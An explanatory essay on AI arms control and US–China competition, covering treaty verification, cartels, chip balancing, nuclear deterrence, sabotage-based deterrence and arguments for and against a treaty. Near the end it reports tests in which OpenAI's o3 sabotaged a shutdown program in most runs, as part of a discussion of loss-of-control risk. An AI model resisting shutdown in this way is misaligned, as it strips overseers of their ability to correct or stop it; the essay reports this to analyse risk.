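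Other assumptions make catching up look faster than it would be under a treaty like Plan A. Gan assumes the cheater can run its whole normal programme in secret, but if auditors watched the main data centres, it would have only its hidden chips. If those made up 1 per cent of its compute, its own research would run at a tenth of the normal speed, and the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 28 months instead of 12. The window also shrinks because compute grows, so a treaty that capped the number of chips would largely stop it from shrinking. Such a cap would be harder to agree than a pause in training alone, because governments would have to give up much of the economic benefit of more computing power.

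Plan A calls for dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier, partly so that nobody can monopolise superintelligence. But Gan finds that agreements are harder to sustain between countries that are more alike, so this openness works against an agreement. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research, it can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. The agreement then cannot start at the original monitoring cost, but it can if that cost is halved. If the countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead, and the outcome depends on how large a lead it needs. Cooperation lasts to month 12.4 if the cheat needs 12 months of full-speed progress, but there is no agreement if six months is enough.

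The danger that makes advocates want a treaty also makes the threat to resume development less credible. In the payoffs above, a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, but the risk is about 80 per cent in the scenario from which Gan takes the model's technical figures. A government that believed the higher figure might prefer to fall behind rather than race, so its rival could cheat without fearing a response. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and that cooperation can then last from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Plan A's threat to disable a cheating state's chips has an advantage here, since it does not require anyone to start racing again.

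### The dead zone

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe doubt that AI suits arms control at all. In a theory published in 2023, they classify technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to get close to learn anything, and if the technology is also widely integrated, close inspection exposes much that is unrelated to the agreement. Monitoring that is good enough to detect cheating is then too dangerous to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and in 2025 they placed AI in it.

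Missile silos are outside the dead zone because they are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. Biotechnology is well inside it. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, as War on the Rocks notes in its account of the dead-zone research, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a state can secretly violate a ban that has no inspections. The convention banned the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist,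 Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

Greed may not fully explain the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States was running a secret programme too, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Without inspections, neither government could show the other that it was complying. An AI treaty without verification could fail in the same way, with each side cheating because it assumes the other already has.

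Advocates of a treaty answer that training a frontier model is much easier to detect than making biological weapons. A cluster of many thousands of advanced chips needs a great deal of power and cooling, and it depends on parts that only a few companies can make. A limit on all large training runs would also apply whatever the model was for, so inspectors would not need to separate military from civilian AI. This is a strong reply to the first half of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, that the two are hard to tell apart. It is a weaker reply to the second half, about intrusive inspections, because inspectors would still enter sites where a country does its commercial and secret work.

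Limiting a technology without distinguishing military from civilian uses also means giving up civilian benefits. Between the world wars, governments could in principle have limited all aircraft instead of trying to tell bombers from airliners, but that would have meant limiting their airlines. A cap on all frontier AI would require a similar sacrifice, and it would probably have to tighten over time. If researchers halved the computation needed to train a given model every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that once took eight times as many. The institute's ban on some research is meant to prevent such gains, but inspectors would again have to monitor work that is easy to hide.

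### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel of states and firms. A cartel is a small group of producers who agree to restrict supply. In AI, the governments and companies that control the best models and the chips behind them could decide together who else gets access, and on what terms. Coe and Vaynman earlier described efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons similarly, as collusion between the superpowers to keep others out. A cartel needs less inspection than a treaty because its members can control outsiders by refusing to supply them. Companies also know who buys their products and what customers do with them, often better than governments do.

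It is less clear how a cartel would restrain its own members. The United States and China could agree to keep dangerous models from terrorists and smaller states while racing each other as fast as before. They would also face a Prisoner's Dilemma over the cartel's rules, so they would still need a way to check each other's compliance.

The members would not have equal power either. Compute is countable because its supply is concentrated, but the United States and its partners control most of that supply. If China replaces foreign chips with its own, foreign sales records will cover less of its compute, and inspectors will have to start counting inside Chinese factories. A deal that gave China reliable access to chips in return for counting them might slow this shift, but it would also reduce the American lead.

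Governments would also have to make their own companies obey the limit. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that under Plan A the United States suddenly directs its industry as China does, and China becomes as open to auditors as the United States. Good measuring devices would not bring about either change. A cartel might make compliance easier to secure in the United States, because companies that gained from the rules would be more willing to follow them. But those companies would also have a reason to support rules that kept competitors out, even if the rules made no one safer.

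## Balancing AI power without a treaty

A government that expects an AI treaty to fail can still try to stop a rival from getting far ahead. It can buy more chips, build more data centres, persuade allies not to supply the rival, and threaten to retaliate if the rival attacks. Waltz would call all of these measures self-help, and none of them requires the rival's consent.

The United States and China already compete in this way, at enormous expense. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that markets may have to finance up to $9 trillion in AI spending over the next five years.

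Alliances matter most for chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, but it depends on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands (Miles Brundage, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). The United States therefore needs its allies' help to keep advanced chips from China.

This differs from the balancing in Waltz's examples, where weaker states combine against the strongest one. Here the United States, the strongest state, leads a coalition that holds back China, the second strongest. China is balancing in the textbook sense by building its own chips and models. American policy is closer to Mearsheimer's advice to keep a lead than to Waltz's advice to have enough power and no more.

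### Is China keeping pace?

Most estimates of the gap compare the best closed models, which are largely American, with the best open-weight models, which are largely Chinese and can be downloaded and run by anyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the closed models reached an open model's current score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

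The gap looks wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind, compared with an average of four months for open models' general ability earlier in the year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government institute AISI, puts the cyber gap for slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Single tests can mislead. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known security flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks.

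Public tests may also understate how far the followers lag, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions.

By most of these measures, China has stayed within a year of the United States, and perhaps within a few months. None of them measures the gap exactly, because companies in both countries may have better models that they have not released. The gap can also shrink in months without shrinking in capability, if progress speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, at least four months behind. He thought this was a smaller gap than before, but that "the months are denser now". If progress has doubled in speed, four months today cover as much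 improvement as eight did before.

A model's score is an even weaker measure of national power. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one has five times the computing power to run them. It could set 500,000 AI agents to work on weapons design or cyber defence while the other ran 100,000. The best open models also take a lot of hardware to run. One recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Scores also don't measure whether an army can use a model well, or whether the model's developer could have built it without copying. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Claude, Anthropic's model. A country that keeps up by copying may fall behind if the leader stops releasing its best models.

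### Why second place may be survivable

Fearon, whose model of arms levels explains why rivals cannot safely disarm completely, thinks the AI race matters less for security than many people fear. Fearon asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. That would require either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

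A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of parts would have to work together, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons would have only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent each, that chance rises to 74 per cent, which still leaves about a one in four chance that at least one weapon survives. The defender can make this harder by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

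A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because states can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. A desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Fearon notes, the great powers could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

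If he is right, AI might make the United States or China far richer, but neither could use the extra wealth to take control of the other's territory. North Korea, for example, has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. In Grieco's formula, k should then be low, because a rival that gained more from AI still could not conquer a state with a secure deterrent.

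Fearon's argument covers nuclear states and their most vital interests, so it is less reassuring for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an invasion. But he guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. AI would not end such crises, and either side might still accept too much risk.

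The opposing view is that nobody can list in advance what a much more capable AI will do. Mowshowitz makes this point in *AI #197*, written in December 2026. American companies and government agencies had just called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption after unexpected advances against existing ones. He adds that some surprises could be terrifying if American companies did not have a large lead. This matters for Fearon's case because Fearon suggests protecting nuclear communications with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. An AI that broke the encryption would leave the printed codes intact, but planners would have lost one of the two protections and would have to consider what other defenses the AI might defeat.

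Fearon replies that no policy could protect anybody if we imagine any power that physics permits. This is a fair complaint about vague threats, but it does not show that the threats are impossible, and a government might reasonably take some precautions against them even if it considered them unlikely.

### When belief is enough to cause an attack

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, points out that governments act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. He is most concerned about preventive attack, in which a state uses force or sabotage to stop a rival's progress before it becomes a threat.

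Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead. An attack would have an even chance of stopping the rival, but the attacker would lose 20 through retaliation and other harm. Attacking would look worthwhile if the government thought the chance of a decisive lead was above 40 per cent (0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20). If Fearon is right and the true chance is 5 per cent, an attack would be a serious mistake, but a government that believed the chance was 50 per cent would still attack.

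Mueller compares this with Japan's position in 1941, when its leaders began a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry in return might not deter it, since a state that is losing the race would gladly lose its weaker programme if the leader lost its stronger one too. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. That is hard for Washington because AI companies have more influence than it does over what people expect, and bold promises help them raise money.

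China might not want to attack. Its leaders could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they need, and try to put it to better use. Mueller observes that sabotage would then work against China's interests.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of preventive attack as a source of stability. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival about to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Each state would expect this response, so none would make a bid for dominance.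 To keep the threat from causing a wider war, the paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and that companies build large data centres away from cities.

Mutual assured AI malfunction takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to stop a project before it succeeds, so the threatening state must know how far its rival has got. Mueller expects outsiders to struggle to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. A new data centre is easy to see, but a better training method may exist only in a company's private code.

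Governments could often mistake an ordinary AI project for a bid for dominance. Suppose a real bid occurs in 5 per cent of years, and intelligence agencies detect 80 per cent of these bids but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would be real (0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095)), so a government that responded to every alarm with sabotage would hit an ordinary project about 70 per cent of the time.

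Even with perfect intelligence, a state would still have to decide what counts as a bid for dominance. Companies improve their models every few months, and there may be no single decisive release. Mueller observes that a precise red line lets a rival come right up to it, while a vague one is easier to misunderstand. Leaders also dislike promises that force them to act, and American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out several such threats in the past decade.

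Unlike bombing, small acts of sabotage may be deniable, which makes them tempting and hard to deter, but acts that are easy to hide may also do too little damage. Crippling the whole American industry would take far more than a few precise strikes, because its data centres are numerous and private companies own most of them. Washington could make them easier to attack to reassure China, but Mueller doubts that this would be physically or politically simple. Bombing also would not recover a model that someone had already copied to another country.

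The threat of sabotage is believable if leaders think a rival's lead in AI would be decisive, which is the issue Fearon raises. If a lead would not be decisive, few governments would risk nuclear war by bombing the rival's data centres, and the rival could ignore the threat. Sabotage therefore deters best when leaders believe a lead would be decisive, but that belief also makes preventive war most likely, because a frightened government might attack too soon, as in Mueller's case.

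Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, also relies on a threat to destroy computing power, but uses it to enforce an agreement. Brundage considers that difference important. A state that threatens force against violations of agreed safety standards has told its rival how to avoid an attack, but one that attacks because it fears falling behind may not have.

### The case against AI arms control

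Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that the United States should avoid an AI treaty altogether. They say that arms control was designed to count weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose tool. The same model could write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack, with nothing for an inspector to see.

Their most serious charge is that China would cheat. They believe American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They cite China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up.

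They would rather deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, the machines that make them, rented computing power and skilled workers. This would require pressuring American allies. They cite estimates that such controls might remain effective for five to ten years, and want the United States to use that time to move as fast as possible.

Because of the legal difference between the two countries, a treaty that relied on each government to police itself would put the United States at a disadvantage. But treaties with dictatorships do not always fail. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, but kept to the INF Treaty, which did. Its compliance seems to have depended partly on whether anyone could check. After the Treaty of Versailles, the victors knew that Germany was cheating and chose not to act, so better detection alone would not have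 helped.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence can be used against export controls as well as against a treaty. They describe three men charged in Singapore with lying about where servers containing restricted chips were going, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments cannot track chips, they would struggle to verify a treaty, but China could also evade export controls. Some of the tracking methods that would let governments deny chips to China would also help them count chips under a treaty.

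Controls can also burden the country that imposes them. According to the journal version of Dodge and Hochberg's article, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. The article also doesn't explain what should happen once China can make enough good chips of its own. The United States would then have less to offer in return for limits, so an advantage that lasts five to ten years could be a reason to negotiate before it ends.

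Ferguson drew the opposite lesson from the Cold War a month before Dodge and Hochberg published their article. He wants a détente built on AI arms control, much as the superpowers turned to limits on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks less competition between the two countries would also ease the pressure on American companies to be ruthless. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that the two governments want different world orders, which no treaty can change, but Washington and Moscow also wanted different world orders when they signed SALT I.

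### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, defends speed for a different reason. She argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while knowing little about each other's limits. Shortening this period would, in her view, leave fewer chances for a fatal misjudgement. She also hopes that advanced AI will help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

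Kreps's argument requires AI progress to be visible as well as fast. Rivals would have to see test results, the size of each other's computing facilities and some information about new models. Kreps acknowledges that this creates a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a country that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own may fall behind. Unreleased models are harder to judge than released ones, and even for models that anyone can test, estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from three to ten months.

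Her argument seems to depend more on visibility than on speed. Slow, visible progress would also reduce uncertainty, and it would leave more time to respond. Fast, visible progress might even prompt the attack that Mueller fears, by showing a government that it was about to lose.

### A danger that balancing cannot deter

Equal power may deter a government from attacking, because the government has something to lose, but it does not restrain an AI system that has escaped its developers' control or prevent an accident. Brundage fears that advanced systems could pursue goals their makers did not choose and that people might be unable to shut them down. In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether OpenAI's o3 model would allow itself to be shut down. According to Dodge and Hochberg, it sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs without an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, and in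 7 of 100 with one. These were artificial tests of a model that could do little harm, but a more capable system that behaved the same way could be dangerous.

Competition can make such failures more likely. Brundage found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor did so first. Companies once held new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside experts typically had a few days to a few weeks to test them. A balance of power gives governments the same reason to hurry.

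Balancing can also spread dangerous abilities to people who aren't restrained by a balance of power. Fearon expects AI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups, who might use it to make biological weapons. Chinese companies have kept pace partly with models that anyone can download. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

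A shared danger changes the payoffs of the race. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, let "restrain" now mean developing AI carefully and "arm" mean racing. Suppose a loss of control would lower each country's payoff by 20, whichever country caused it. If each country that races adds a 7.5 per cent chance of this, its racing lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 on average. If both race, each loses about 3. The table shows one country's payoffs at three levels of risk.

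| Risk added by each country that races | Both are careful | It races alone | Both race | It is careful alone | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 7.5% | 3 | 3.5 | −2 | −1.5 | Race only if the rival is careful |
| 15% | 3 | 2 | −5 | −3 | Be careful, whatever the rival does |

When the risk is 7.5 per cent, the game is Chicken. Above 10 per cent, a country prefers to be careful even if it could race alone. If both governments believed the risk was above 10 per cent, each would slow down out of self-interest, without a treaty.

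This is more likely if Fearon's argument is right. If a lead would be decisive, so that racing alone were worth 9 instead of 5, the risk would have to exceed 30 per cent before a country preferred to be careful alongside a careful rival. A government that expects to gain less from a lead will slow down at a lower level of risk.

But governments act on the risk they believe in. If one country puts the risk at 15 per cent and its rival puts it at zero, the rival decides by the top row alone and races. The worried country then expects −3 if it stays careful and −5 if it races too. Building up its own power, the usual realist remedy, would make its position worse. The worried country has to change the rival's mind about the risk, offer it something to slow down, or stop it by force.

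Leaders' public statements suggest that this problem is real. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on government reviews of new models, saying he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. In June, Ferguson recounts, he signed a weaker version that asks some companies to submit powerful models voluntarily 30 days before release. A leader who thought the risk was 15 per cent would have had a selfish reason to demand more of them.

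Evidence could change such views. Brundage thinks neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI. Each could therefore gain by showing the other how its own systems have failed in tests, even while they compete. But research on controlling AI can also make it more useful, so a government that cares mainly about its lead may keep that research to itself.
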